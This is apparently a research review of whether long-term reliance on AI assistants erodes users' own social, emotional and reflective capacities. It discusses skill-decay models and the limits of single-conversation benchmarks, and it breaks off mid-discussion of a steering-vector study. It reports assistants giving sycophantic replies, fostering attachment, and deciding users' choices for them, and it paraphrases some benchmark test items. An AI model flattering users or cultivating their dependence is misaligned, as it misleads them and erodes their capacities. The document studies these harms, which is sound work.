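# Measuring Gradual Loss of Users' Own Capacities from Long-Term Reliance on AI Assistants

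## What it means to lose a capacity through reliance on an assistant

Many people now use AI assistants for things they used to do themselves, including personal tasks such as working out what to say to an angry relative, calming down after a bad day or deciding whether to change careers. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports that 12% of American teenagers and more than 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. Skills tend to fade without practice, so researchers in psychology, medicine and computer science have begun to ask whether months or years of such help could leave users less able to manage alone. So far they have mostly measured short-term changes in how people perform, what they prefer and what they expect from others, and there is little evidence yet of lasting loss in personal skills.

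In January, Ruth, an invented user, pastes a curt message from her sister into an assistant and asks how to answer. The draft is kinder than hers would have been, and the quarrel ends. By spring she opens the assistant on evenings when work has gone badly, and ten minutes with it usually calms her. In summer she gets two job offers and asks the assistant which to take before she has thought about it for long. By December she takes every quarrel, bad evening and hard decision to the assistant first. She has rated nearly all of these conversations helpful, and they were, but those ratings don't measure whether she could still manage without it.

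The assistant probably sometimes agreed with her more than her side of the story deserved. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, found sycophantic replies (ones that affirm the user's views whether or not they deserve it) in 9% of the chats in which people sought guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. A later Claude model gave sycophantic replies to relationship questions half as often as its predecessor.

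### Three capacities

In this report, a capacity is something a person can do without the assistant, whether or not they usually do it. Ruth's year involves three capacities.

Tolerance for effortful human interaction is the ability to stay in a conversation that is slow, uncomfortable or unrewarding. It can mean explaining oneself twice, hearing out a disagreement, compromising, or waiting two days for a reply. People constantly need this tolerance with each other but almost never with an assistant. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI romantic partners, some participants described relationships in which they could attend almost entirely to their own needs, and one said she had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend. The researchers infer that friction, compromise and mutual care may come to feel less worthwhile. Someone who feels this way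 may still be good at compromising.

Self-soothing, or reducing one's own distress, is one ordinary way to recover from an upset. People also calm themselves through friends and partners, which psychologists call interpersonal emotion regulation. *FRIENDS*, a study of adult friendships, treats this as a frequent part of daily life. Self-soothing also differs from distress tolerance, which is withstanding a bad feeling rather than reducing it. *Breath holding duration as a measure of distress tolerance* points out that the term can refer either to how much distress a person believes they can bear or to the act of bearing it. These can differ, since many people who feel sure that they cannot cope do cope.

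Unaided reflection means thinking through a problem or decision alone, which includes finding the real question, producing reasons on each side, catching one's own mistakes, and settling on a view one can stand behind. It draws on learned skills and on basic abilities such as working memory and attention. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, argue that these differ in how easily they change. Skills need practice to form and to last, whereas basic abilities barely change even with deliberate training, so handing work to AI should threaten the skills first. They leave open whether doing so for decades, or throughout early childhood, could also weaken the basic abilities. They do not extend the argument to self-soothing or patience with other people, and it is not obvious that it applies to them.

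### What can change while the rest stays put

Capacity loss is a decline in a person's unaided capacity that persists after the assistant is gone. Researchers usually call it deskilling when it happens at work. Several other changes that can occur in heavy users are often mistaken for capacity loss.

The World Health Organization distinguishes capacity from performance when describing disability. In its classification of functioning, summarised in WHO's *The ICF* (2024), capacity is what someone can do in a standardised environment, often a clinical assessment, and performance is what they actually do in their usual one. Ruth's usual environment includes the assistant, so her everyday results are performance in WHO's sense. To learn about her capacity, somebody has to observe her working on a task without the assistant. How well she does is her unaided performance, which is noisy evidence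 of capacity because a bad night's sleep can lower it without changing her capacity.

Willingness is how much effort or discomfort a person will accept before giving up or asking for help. Ruth may be able to write the hard letter to her sister in an hour, but stop after ten minutes because she knows an assistant could draft it in ten seconds. A tester who sees only the unfinished letter cannot tell whether she lacked the ability or the willingness to finish it.

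Preference, meaning which source of help a person would choose, can also change by itself. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day. By the end, the gap between participants' inclination to ask the AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among those with an affirming chatbot than among those with a neutral one. The affirming group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70). Yet the two groups did not differ detectably in the time they spent with other people, and the researchers call the drop in satisfaction "perceptual rather than behavioral". These ratings and reports do not measure how well anyone handled a difficult conversation.

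Reliance is how often a person brings a task or a feeling to the assistant instead of handling it alone or with other people. Suppose Ruth's closest friend moves to the other side of the world, and Ruth starts having their late-night conversations with the assistant instead. Her reliance has risen, although she would still rather talk to her friend and is no worse at anything.

Dependence is reliance that a person finds hard or distressing to stop, and it can occur without any loss of capacity. Someone can be miserable through a three-day outage, check every hour whether the service is back, and still settle a quarrel competently in the meantime. Capacity can also fall without dependence. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than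 a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

This matters for the figures that companies publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share of weekly users with possible signs of heightened attachment at around 0.15%. The signs OpenAI looks for include exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Ruth, who sees her friends and keeps her job, might not be counted, however much she had forgotten how to do. Questionnaires have a similar gap. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25. The 74 who called themselves dependent did not score as dependent on existing scales. Participants understood dependence as a mix of chronic use, efficiency and delegation, and described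 abilities that felt as if they were withering. These reports of loss are useful, but nobody tested the abilities.

### Losing, never learning, and adjusting

Ruth had decades of experience with family quarrels before she started using the assistant, but a fifteen-year-old who has taken every falling-out to a chatbot since the age of twelve may have little skill to lose. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on the training of doctors, distinguishes deskilling, the atrophy of a skill the learner once had, from never-skilling, the failure to develop it at all because AI stood in during the formative stage. Deskilling shows up as a drop from a person's own earlier results, but never-skilling produces no drop, so researchers can find it only by comparing the person with peers who learned without the tool. According to the paper, there is not yet any direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees.

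The worry that someone may never learn to self-soothe has an obvious basis in childhood development. *A theory of intervention model to define the essential characteristics of music* describes how infants calm down with a caregiver's help, toddlers begin to regulate themselves with coaching, and preschoolers practise doing it more independently. This sequence alone doesn't show whether an always-available chatbot could interrupt a later stage of that learning.

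*AI as Teammate* adds mis-skilling, in which the learner absorbs wrong lessons from the AI's output. This would happen to Ruth if she learned from a year of sympathetic replies that she is usually the wronged party. Her judgment would be worse, even though she had practised and felt confident.

A decline in what people can do alone may be temporary. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people persisted less and did worse alone after only brief use of AI. One explanation they offer is that an assistant that finishes tasks in seconds shifts people's reference point, so the same work done alone feels longer and harder than before. That shift can reverse. If Ruth is slow and irritable for a week without the assistant, but in the third week writes to her sister as well as she ever did, she has gone through a temporary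 adjustment. To distinguish this from a loss, researchers need a removal test, which measures people after the assistant is withdrawn and compares them with people who never had it. They also need to repeat the test once the first shock has worn off. Liu and colleagues warn that if sustained use wears down motivation, the effects will build up over years and be hard to reverse by the time anyone notices them. This is a forecast, since their participants used AI only briefly.

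### Who has raised the concern

Six researchers at Google have set out what they see as the bargain in everyday AI use. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that developers train assistants on what satisfies users in the moment and pay too little attention to what happens to them later. They go through four sides of well-being and set the immediate value beside the possible long-term cost. Their main entries, abridged:

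| Side of well-being | Near-term value | Long-term risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | Less mental load, faster work, help across gaps in skill | Atrophy of critical thinking, recall and creativity; skills that fail to form |
| Social health | Advice, practice for hard conversations, company | Atrophy of interpersonal skills, "reduced tolerance for human friction", withdrawal |
| Affective well-being | Relief from bad feelings, support at any hour | Emotional dependence, "lowered emotional resilience" |
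| Identity and agency | Space to explore and disclose without judgement, more confidence | Less trust in oneself, less sense of owning one's work |

This is a synthesis of other people's research, and the amount of evidence behind its entries varies a lot. For both of the quoted risks, Denton and colleagues cite Ibrahim and colleagues, who measured people's expectations after a single conversation, and their preferences and satisfaction over three weeks. These measures are quite different from resilience or tolerance. The other works they cite for those two entries are a discussion of the risks and benefits of companion AI and a qualitative analysis of harms from emotional dependence on the chatbot Replika.

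In *Brainrot*, a position paper, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that AI researchers have hardly studied the problem. They searched the titles and abstracts of roughly 18,000 papers from the leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on threats to users' cognition or mental health, none of which concerned deskilling. More than 2,000 concerned AI safety in some form. A keyword search of AI conferences will miss work in medicine and psychology, so their results show neglect only by the people who build the systems. They attribute this neglect partly to the difficulty of noticing the early decline of a skill, whereas anyone can see and flag a toxic sentence.

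In the opinion article *The comfort paradox in emotional AI*, Anish, Cherian and colleagues (2026) worry about digital comfort that "alleviates anxiety in the moment but weakens emotional resilience over time". They see the risk in habitual substitution, where quick reassurance becomes a person's main way of coping, and say that comfort from an AI is not harmful in itself. In the US survey that Scientific American cites, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing their own skills through over-reliance on AI.

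### When a decline is a harm

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2026) studied cancer specialists who plan radiation treatment with an AI system. Staff described skills fading while results were good, and a hospital administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?"

Chalkidis and Søgaard concede that an adult who already knows arithmetic gives up little or nothing by buying a calculator. Surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became standard never learned to operate without it, and *AI as Teammate* notes that they do not need to. The evidence of damage is also less solid than the alarm suggests. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists one contested observational study of doctors, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings, and sets them against many contrary results from earlier technologies.

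An assistant can also teach. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment in which high-school students learned a new mathematical concept. Students whose AI tool would solve the practice problems for them did better in practice than classmates without AI, but worse on a later test, when everyone worked alone. Those whose tool questioned them like a tutor did no worse on the test than the classmates without AI. For Ruth, the equivalent would be an assistant that makes her rehearse the talk with her sister. Denton and colleagues agree that such practice can build confidence for the real conversation, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) allows that well-designed companions might help people bring more maturity and skill to their relationships.

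The sceptics have a good case on the state of the evidence, but the calculator comparison holds up less well for personal tasks, because the right choice of partner, unlike the answer to a sum, depends on who is choosing. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a conference abstract in philosophy, makes a similar distinction. It accepts the use of a pocket calculator but objects to relying on a language model to choose whom to date. It argues for protecting the capacities that make up human autonomy, which are those for informed decisions over a lifetime, those for democratic decision-making, and those that AI cannot simulate, such as moral thinking. The last group is hard to defend, since what AI can simulate changes from year to year. The argument from autonomy does not need it, and would hold even if the model's dating advice were excellent.

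A decline counts as a harm if the person still needs the capacity, did not choose to give it up, or would find it hard to regain. Need usually matters most. Ruth's sister wants to talk to Ruth, and Ruth can't rely on a draft during that conversation. At the hospital, a specialist who works out radiation doses feared what would happen if the planning system went down for a week. People can also need a skill while the AI is running, because somebody has to judge its work.

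It is harder to determine whether a person chose the loss. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant to behave, reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" what they are doing. That seems right for code, since someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. But if Ruth's abilities decline slowly, there is no moment at which she decides to let them go, and the test depends on her capacity for reflection, which may itself have weakened. A child who never acquires a skill has not chosen to give it up. Still, if Ruth considers the matter carefully and is content to have her letters drafted for the rest of her life, an outsider who calls this a harm is overruling her. Denton and colleagues acknowledge this problem of paternalism, since standards of well-being differ between people and cultures.

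*AI as Teammate* says that deskilling can, in principle, be remedied simply by bringing back the practice that the AI displaced. If two weeks of that practice restored Ruth's earlier skill in dealing with her sister, the loss would be a nuisance. Mis-skilling is worse, because a person has to unlearn the wrong lesson before the right one can settle. How much practice recovery would take is unknown even for ordinary work skills. Cash and colleagues list as open questions whether refresher training could maintain skills where people routinely hand the work to AI, and how often they would need it.

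## How repeated reliance could weaken a capacity

A year of relying on the assistant could leave Ruth worse at managing alone in several ways. Her skill could fade from disuse, or she could miss the practice that would have improved it. Ordinary effort could start to feel harder. Quick relief could keep her from learning that bad moods pass on their own. Her doing badly without the assistant wouldn't by itself show which of these had happened. They differ in who is at risk, how fast the change comes and what would undo it.

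### Disuse

A learned skill can fade when a person stops using it, whether or not AI is involved. Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, tested 25 medical students who had taken an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification and then did almost none for a year. Placing twelve stitches in a silicone tube took them a median of 28.5 minutes after the course and 34.1 minutes a year later, and median errors rose from 42 to 56. They kept about 76% of the speed they had gained on the course. When they tried again after a break of about five minutes, their speed returned to its earlier level, but the quality of their work did not. Part of the apparent loss may have come from a lack of warm-up, since the students had warmed up before the earlier tests but not before the one-year test.

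If disuse is the cause, the loss depends on how long ago the person last used the skill, whatever her reason for stopping. If Ruth's sister had spent the year on an expedition without a phone, Ruth would have lost as much skill at quarrelling with her as she loses by sending AI-written drafts. The loss should also take a while to appear. *Surgery and technical skill decay*, a review, gives 11 weeks as the shortest interval before surgical skills decline, and only for fairly difficult tasks. A four-week trial would end well before then. But these are manual skills, and patience with a relative may fade faster or more slowly.

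### Lost practice

Ruth can also fall behind without forgetting anything. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes people who are using a skill they have largely formed from people who are still forming one. The same person can be doing both, as when an experienced programmer starts using an unfamiliar library. For someone still learning, struggling to recall, check and correct is part of how the skill forms, so an assistant that takes over that work also takes away the learning that comes from it.

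Lost practice, like never-skilling, therefore shows up as a growing gap with peers. Beginners should lose the most. The effect should also depend heavily on which part of the work the assistant takes over. In the high-school mathematics experiment described earlier, only the students whose AI would solve the practice problems did detectably worse on the later exam, by 17% according to Fan. The students with the tutor-like version used the same model, so access to AI alone cannot explain the difference.

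Comparisons between people who choose to use AI and people who don't are much weaker evidence than comparisons between randomly assigned groups. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, which could explain the gap without any loss of skill.

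### A shifted reference point

People and animals seem to judge effort against what they are used to. In *Worth the work?* (Burrell, Pastor-Bernier and Schultz, 2023), two rhesus macaques chose between options that offered different amounts of juice for moving a joystick against different levels of resistance. They were more willing to choose a harder option after recent hard work. Their choices fitted a model in which the animal compares each effort with an expectation it updates from recent trials. The same process could explain why people gave up sooner after brief AI help in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, since the help may have lowered the effort they expected.

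If Ruth's reference point has shifted, she should stop sooner but do as well as ever when something keeps her going, such as a large reward. The change should come quickly and fade once hard work is normal again, since the monkeys' expectations shifted within a single session. By itself this is a change in willingness, but it could lead to a loss of capacity because someone who gives up sooner gets less practice.

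Reliance may also weaken a capacity more slowly, by making effort less appealing. *The pleasure of effort* describes "learned industriousness", first seen in rats and children who worked longer at a task after researchers had rewarded them for doing something hard rather than something easy. Effort that regularly leads to a reward seems to become more attractive. If most of Ruth's rewards now come without effort, she might lose some of her taste for it, and a week without the assistant would not restore it, because she would need to relearn through repeated experience that effort leads to rewards. Nobody in these experiments used an assistant, so applying the findings to Ruth is extrapolation.

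### Avoidance

Clinical psychologists use avoidance to explain why some fears last. A man who is afraid of lifts takes the stairs, and his relief makes him more likely to take them again. He never learns that his fear would have peaked and subsided inside the lift. Asking for reassurance can work the same way. Ruth opens the assistant soon after a bad evening begins, feels better within ten minutes and credits the conversation. She might have felt better by ten o'clock anyway, but she no longer waits long enough to find out.

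This route changes what Ruth believes, so we would expect her to overestimate how long her distress will last. When she uses the assistant should matter more than how much she uses it. Someone who talks the evening over with the assistant every night, but only after her mood has begun to lift, should be unaffected. None of the other routes predicts that difference. A few evenings without help might correct the belief, provided Ruth notices that she calmed down.

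People have always turned to friends for comfort, and this does not usually stop them from learning to cope. But friends are sometimes asleep or busy, so people have to get through some evenings alone. An assistant is available every evening, which could leave people with less practice at coping by themselves. This is still a conjecture, borrowed from the treatment of anxiety.

### A worked example with invented numbers

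Disuse and lost practice are easy to combine in an equation. The one below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *c* be Ruth's capacity, from 0 to 1, and *u* the share of occasions that she handles alone. Each week her capacity changes by:

0.10*u*(1 − *c*) − 0.02(1 − *u*)*c*

The term before the minus sign is the gain from practice, which grows with the share of occasions she handles alone and with how much she has left to learn. The term after it is the loss from disuse, which is larger when she hands over more occasions and when she has more capacity to lose. If she handles half of the occasions alone, the two terms cancel at a capacity of 0.83, and her capacity stays at that level. The table shows what happens if she then handles only a tenth of them alone, and it includes two beginners who start at 0.10 for comparison.

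| | Start | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 1 year | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, now handling a tenth alone | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Beginner handling a tenth alone | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Beginner handling half alone | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

A four-week trial would detect only about a tenth of Ruth's eventual loss, and researchers could easily mistake a drop of 0.05 for a bad day. The beginner who relies heavily on the assistant improves every week, so researchers who compared her only with her own earlier results would miss that she is 0.50 behind the other beginner after a year.

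Recovery is slow too. If Ruth went back to handling everything alone after that year, she would need about eleven weeks to regain 0.83. If she handled half, she would reach only 0.65 in that time.

These results depend on the invented rates. If forgetting were ten times slower, the same change of habits would take Ruth from 0.98 to 0.92 in a year, which hardly anyone would notice. The example also fixes her reliance in advance, whereas real users adjust how much they rely on an assistant to how well it works for them.

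### When reliance responds to results

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, let skill and reliance change together. Their model follows a user's skill, θ, and the share of tasks she hands to the AI, *p*, both between 0 and 1. The AI has a fixed skill, θₐ. The shortfall of any piece of work is (1 − skill)², so perfect work has a shortfall of zero. The two quantities change over time as follows:

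dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]

d*p*/dt = κ*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Δ sets how strongly skill decays on the tasks the user hands over, and κ sets how fast the user's reliance adapts. In the square brackets of the skill equation, practice raises skill and disuse lowers it, much as in the worked example. If *p* is held fixed, skill settles at a single level, which is the same as in the worked example when Δ is 0.2. In the reliance equation, *p* rises whenever the AI's work is better than the user's own and falls whenever it is worse.

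Once reliance can adapt, almost every user drifts towards either full skill with no reliance or no skill with total reliance. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each extreme. At the paper's default values (AI skill θₐ = 0.5 and Δ = 2), two users who both start with a skill of 0.5 drift towards opposite extremes if one hands over 30% of her tasks and the other 36%. The user at 30% gains slightly more from practice than she forgets, so her skill rises just above the AI's. She sees that her own work is now better, so she hands over less and practises more. The user at 36% forgets slightly more than she gains, falls just below the AI, and hands over more and more.

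A better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely. When θₐ is 0.8, a user whose skill matches the AI's must delegate less than about 11% of her tasks to avoid that outcome.

Theorem 3.5 compares a user who starts out less skilled than the AI with the same person working without it. At first the AI user gets better results, because the AI's work is better than her own. But after some finite time her results become worse than they would have been without it, and they stay worse. This happens because the person working alone practises on every task, so her skill keeps rising and eventually passes the AI's. From then on she does better than both the AI and her less practised counterpart. The gap gradually closes if the AI user is on the high-skill side of the boundary, but never closes if she is on the low-skill side.

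The proof assumes that anyone who keeps practising alone will approach perfect skill, and so will overtake any imperfect AI. Many people level off well before that. If Ruth's letters would never get beyond 0.6 and the assistant writes at 0.8, her results with it could always stay better than what she would achieve by practising alone, even while her own skill declined.

The main model also assumes a single skill, a stream of similar tasks and accurate feedback from an outside judge, which Ruth doesn't have for her letters. In the model, reliance depends only on whose work scores better, although the score can include time and effort. The user learns nothing from tasks she hands over, and without practice her skill decays to zero.

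Huang and Vishnoi relax several of these assumptions, often using simulations rather than proofs. If users learn from the AI's output as strongly as they forget, the low end rises from zero to half of the AI's skill, but it does not disappear. If users overrate the AI, more of them end up at the low end. That variant may fit personal tasks well, because a reply that takes Ruth's side could easily seem better than it is. Huang and Vishnoi say the model describes qualitative patterns and is not calibrated to real people. They also name results that would count against it, such as a finding that early reliance made no difference to later skill among people who started out equally skilled.

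### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use similar equations to reach much more alarming conclusions. In their model, human capability *H* grows with practice and shrinks with delegation *D*:

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

Here α is the rate of learning, β is the rate of forgetting, and the small number ε allows someone with no capability to start learning. A second equation makes delegation grow when the AI's capability, *K*, exceeds the human's, and when other people delegate. In simulations of 100 people, average capability stays above 0.80 as long as *K* is below 0.80. It is 0.59 when *K* is 0.85 and only 0.16 when *K* is 0.90. Park and colleagues place a critical threshold at about 0.85. In the simulations, making people do a fifth of their tasks unaided preserves 92% more capability, but that still raises the average only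 from 0.16 to 0.31.

Park and colleagues support the model with published declines from four fields, but they calculate the forgetting rate from each decline, using β = −ln(1 − decline)/time. The mathematics students' 17% deficit after four sessions gives a rate of 0.047 per session, and a 21% fall in doctors' detection rates over 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopy gives 0.02 per week. Putting each rate back into the equation returns the decline it came from, whatever its size, so the agreement does not independently confirm the model. They acknowledge that fits of this kind have "zero degrees of freedom".

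Some of the inputs are also not declines. The mathematics figure is a gap between groups of students who were still learning, which suggests lost practice rather than forgetting. The 38% figure for airline pilots is the share who failed certain tasks, and the 30% figure for satellite navigation users is an estimate based on a correlation.

A more demanding test uses 102 national mathematics scores from PISA, the international school assessment, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three shared parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation and does better than models with 16 and 30 parameters on a measure that penalises complexity. But it also needs a starting value for each country, which the count of three seems to leave out, so part of the close fit may only mean that countries with high scores at the start kept scoring high.

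The bigger problem is that Park and colleagues used internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, in years when hardly any pupils had an AI chatbot. Anything else that changed with internet use could produce the same pattern. They also took delegation from the data instead of having the model generate it, so they never tested the feedback that causes the collapse. They acknowledge that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model.

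Their own equation doesn't support their claim that the loss is practically irreversible. They write that a person with no capability would need about 2,000 time units to recover to 0.5 once the AI is gone. Solving the equation with their values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01) gives about 92, because learning speeds up as capability returns. At their baseline forgetting rate, capability also takes about 92 time units to fall from 0.8 to 0.05 under total delegation. Recovery in this model is slow, but it doesn't take the "centuries" they warn of.

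Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. In their model, AI can strengthen or weaken people's reasoning and knowledge, and different settings produce smooth decline, sudden collapse or repeating cycles. The paper calls irreversible decline "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question".

### What would count against gradual loss

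A plateau could count against the worked example, depending on its height and timing, since the worked example also levels off eventually. If Ruth's unaided results slipped to 0.78 in the first month and then stayed there for a year while her habits remained the same, the worked example would be wrong about her, and a small adjustment at the start would be a better explanation. Researchers would need to include unfamiliar tasks before trusting such a plateau. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models a loss that can stay partly hidden as long as the tasks are routine.

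Full recovery after a short break from the assistant would also be evidence against lasting loss. In the worked example, Ruth handles everything alone for two weeks and improves only from 0.47 to 0.57. If she were back at 0.83 by then, a shifted reference point or an intact skill that needed warming up would be a more likely explanation. The test would have to score both quality and speed, since the surgical students recovered only one of the two.

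People might also improve by learning from the assistant, as some short experiments have found. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let some of them use AI. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, the students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Most of those who used AI worked with it, typically by asking for explanations, and the gains faded among the few who had it write for them. Both groups spent about the same time on the task, but outside the laboratory many people use AI to finish sooner, which leaves them less time to learn.

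Social skills can improve as well. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people practiced conversations and an AI coach gave them feedback on skills such as acknowledging feelings and holding back unwanted advice. They then used these skills better in later conversations. Fan reports an average improvement of 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect, from a trial of this kind of practice with 968 people. Evidence on older technology is also somewhat reassuring. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills.

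Short experiments cannot settle whether repeated reliance weakens a capacity. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that worse results after brief AI use do not establish a durable loss, and the same caution applies to brief gains. Gains from coaching are not evidence against the lost-practice explanation, because it predicts no harm when users still do the work themselves. Steady or rising unaided results over many months, among people who hand over as much work as Ruth does, would count against it.

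## Why single-session tests miss gradual harm

To find out whether Ruth is losing a capacity, somebody would have to follow her for months and test her without the assistant. The single-session tests that developers and academics usually run on assistants do neither. Each test scores one conversation with a real or simulated user. Several now cover emotional dependence, and some are carefully made, but they all measure the assistant's behaviour.

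### What the tests take in and score

The simplest tests score one reply to one message. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) listed user behaviours they found in Reddit posts about bonds with chatbots, such as naming the assistant or preferring it to people. They then had language models write 368 messages that display these behaviours. Each assistant answers every message once, and another model rates the reply low, medium or high on eight traits. Four traits encourage companionship: uncritical agreement, human-like claims, attempts to keep the user talking, and presenting AI as better than people. The other four set boundaries, for instance by pointing the user to friends or a professional.

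In one test item, a user thanks the assistant and says that she loves talking to it and feels that nobody else truly understands her. Her message is the only information the item gives about her. OpenAI's o3-mini replied that it was glad, added "I'm here anytime", and told her that she also deserved support from the people around her. Kaffee and colleagues count the first two remarks as encouraging companionship and the last as setting a boundary, so one reply can count as both. Google's Gemma-3 answered that her message "really brightens my day", while Claude encouraged her to look after her human relationships. Across all items, all four assistants encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries.

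HumaneBench covers more ground. According to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*, its makers put 15 models through 800 situations, such as a teenager's worries about body image, under three sets of conditions. Two-thirds of the models turned harmful when simple instructions told them to disregard well-being. Most behaved safely by default, as Rumage (2025) reports in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*

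Newer tests use whole conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety testing. The first version checked whether replies broke OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence. In a later version, a simulated user talks to the model at length and adapts to its replies, and the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives a score of 0.963 for the new model and 0.995 for its predecessor, or about 37 violations per thousand messages instead of 5, although the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI saw no increase in violations when it tried the model with real users, and is looking into the mismatch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than the previous one on a test of emotional reliance for under-18s, which consists of difficult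 examples from real use.

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tests how assistants respond as a user grows more attached. One of its simulated users is Priya, a 41-year-old lawyer who begins by asking about a difficult friendship. Over up to 12 exchanges, the model playing her moves from appreciation to treating the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in her life. Two judge models score every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the attachment) on seven signals, such as whether the assistant accepts decisions that the user hands over. By the main judge's scores, six of the eight models reinforced attachment significantly more in conversations where the user escalated in every way the test allows than in matched control conversations. The two judges ranked the models in the same order but reached opposite conclusions on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons,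 so a small difference between two models' scores is weak evidence that the models differ.

In the largest of these tests, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 six-turn conversations between simulated users and ten models. A judge model checked each conversation for one of 809 behaviours. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where they avoided the harmful behaviours in only 16.3% of evaluations. They often failed there by doing a student's thinking for them. In one conversation that recalls Ruth's summer, a model first offered a balanced way to think about a job offer, then told the user to turn the job down when the user pressed for a definite answer. A test that scored only the first reply would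 have missed this change.

### What a transcript leaves out

Longer conversations reveal more about the assistant, but they don't measure what the user can do without it. Suppose the assistant drafts the same apology for two people. One is a retired mediator with a broken wrist, who could have written it herself and loses nothing. The other is a fifteen-year-old who has never settled a quarrel alone and has just missed a chance to learn. A test that scores the draft must give both cases the same mark. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for emotional companions, acknowledges a similar limit in its metrics, which cover the quality of the dialogue but not dependence in long-term use.

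Simulated users make this worse because they have no capacity to lose. Priya, for example, cannot forget how to deal with her friend. Even her growing attachment comes from her instructions. Singh and colleagues tell the model playing her that its user has a deep psychological need to escalate and should keep going when the assistant pushes back. In a study of real people, growing attachment would be a finding rather than part of the setup. The researchers could instead program a simulated user whose skills decline with disuse, as Ruth's do in the worked example. But the size of the decline would depend on the forgetting rate they chose, and they could learn the right rate only from research on real people.

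Good replies can also add up to a bad outcome. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a paper on detecting risky patterns in AI companionship, points out that a single supportive response may be appropriate on its own. Ruth's first draft from the assistant ended a quarrel. Her hundredth is probably just as good, but by then she has stopped writing to her sister without help. The worked example doesn't factor in the quality of the replies, so in it she loses as much ability from excellent drafts as from mediocre ones.

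Archiwaranguprok and colleagues use conversations of several turns partly because some behaviours become worrying only when repeated. But six turns cover about one evening's use, and Ruth's habit took months to form. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an assistant, describes a group of users who compulsively sought reassurance. They often admitted to using the AI as a crutch but kept doing so. Most still regarded it as a tool and mentioned friends, partners or therapists. Someone who read one of these conversations might see only a kind reply to an anxious person with plenty of human support. Reading all of one person's conversations would reveal the habit, but not whether that person could still calm down alone.

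### When early satisfaction misleads

Developers commonly train assistants on people's ratings of conversations or choices between pairs of replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Denton and colleagues point out that comfort shows up in such ratings immediately, while an effect on someone's ability to regulate their emotions is much harder to see.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well early preferences last. The researchers used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activations, to make the open model Llama-3.1-70B more or less relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had personal experiences and shows an interest in the user. They made versions at five strengths, from −1 (cold and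 formal) through 0 (unaltered) to +1 (the warmest). Participants could not easily talk the model out of its steered manner, whereas they might have been able to if the researchers had used written instructions.

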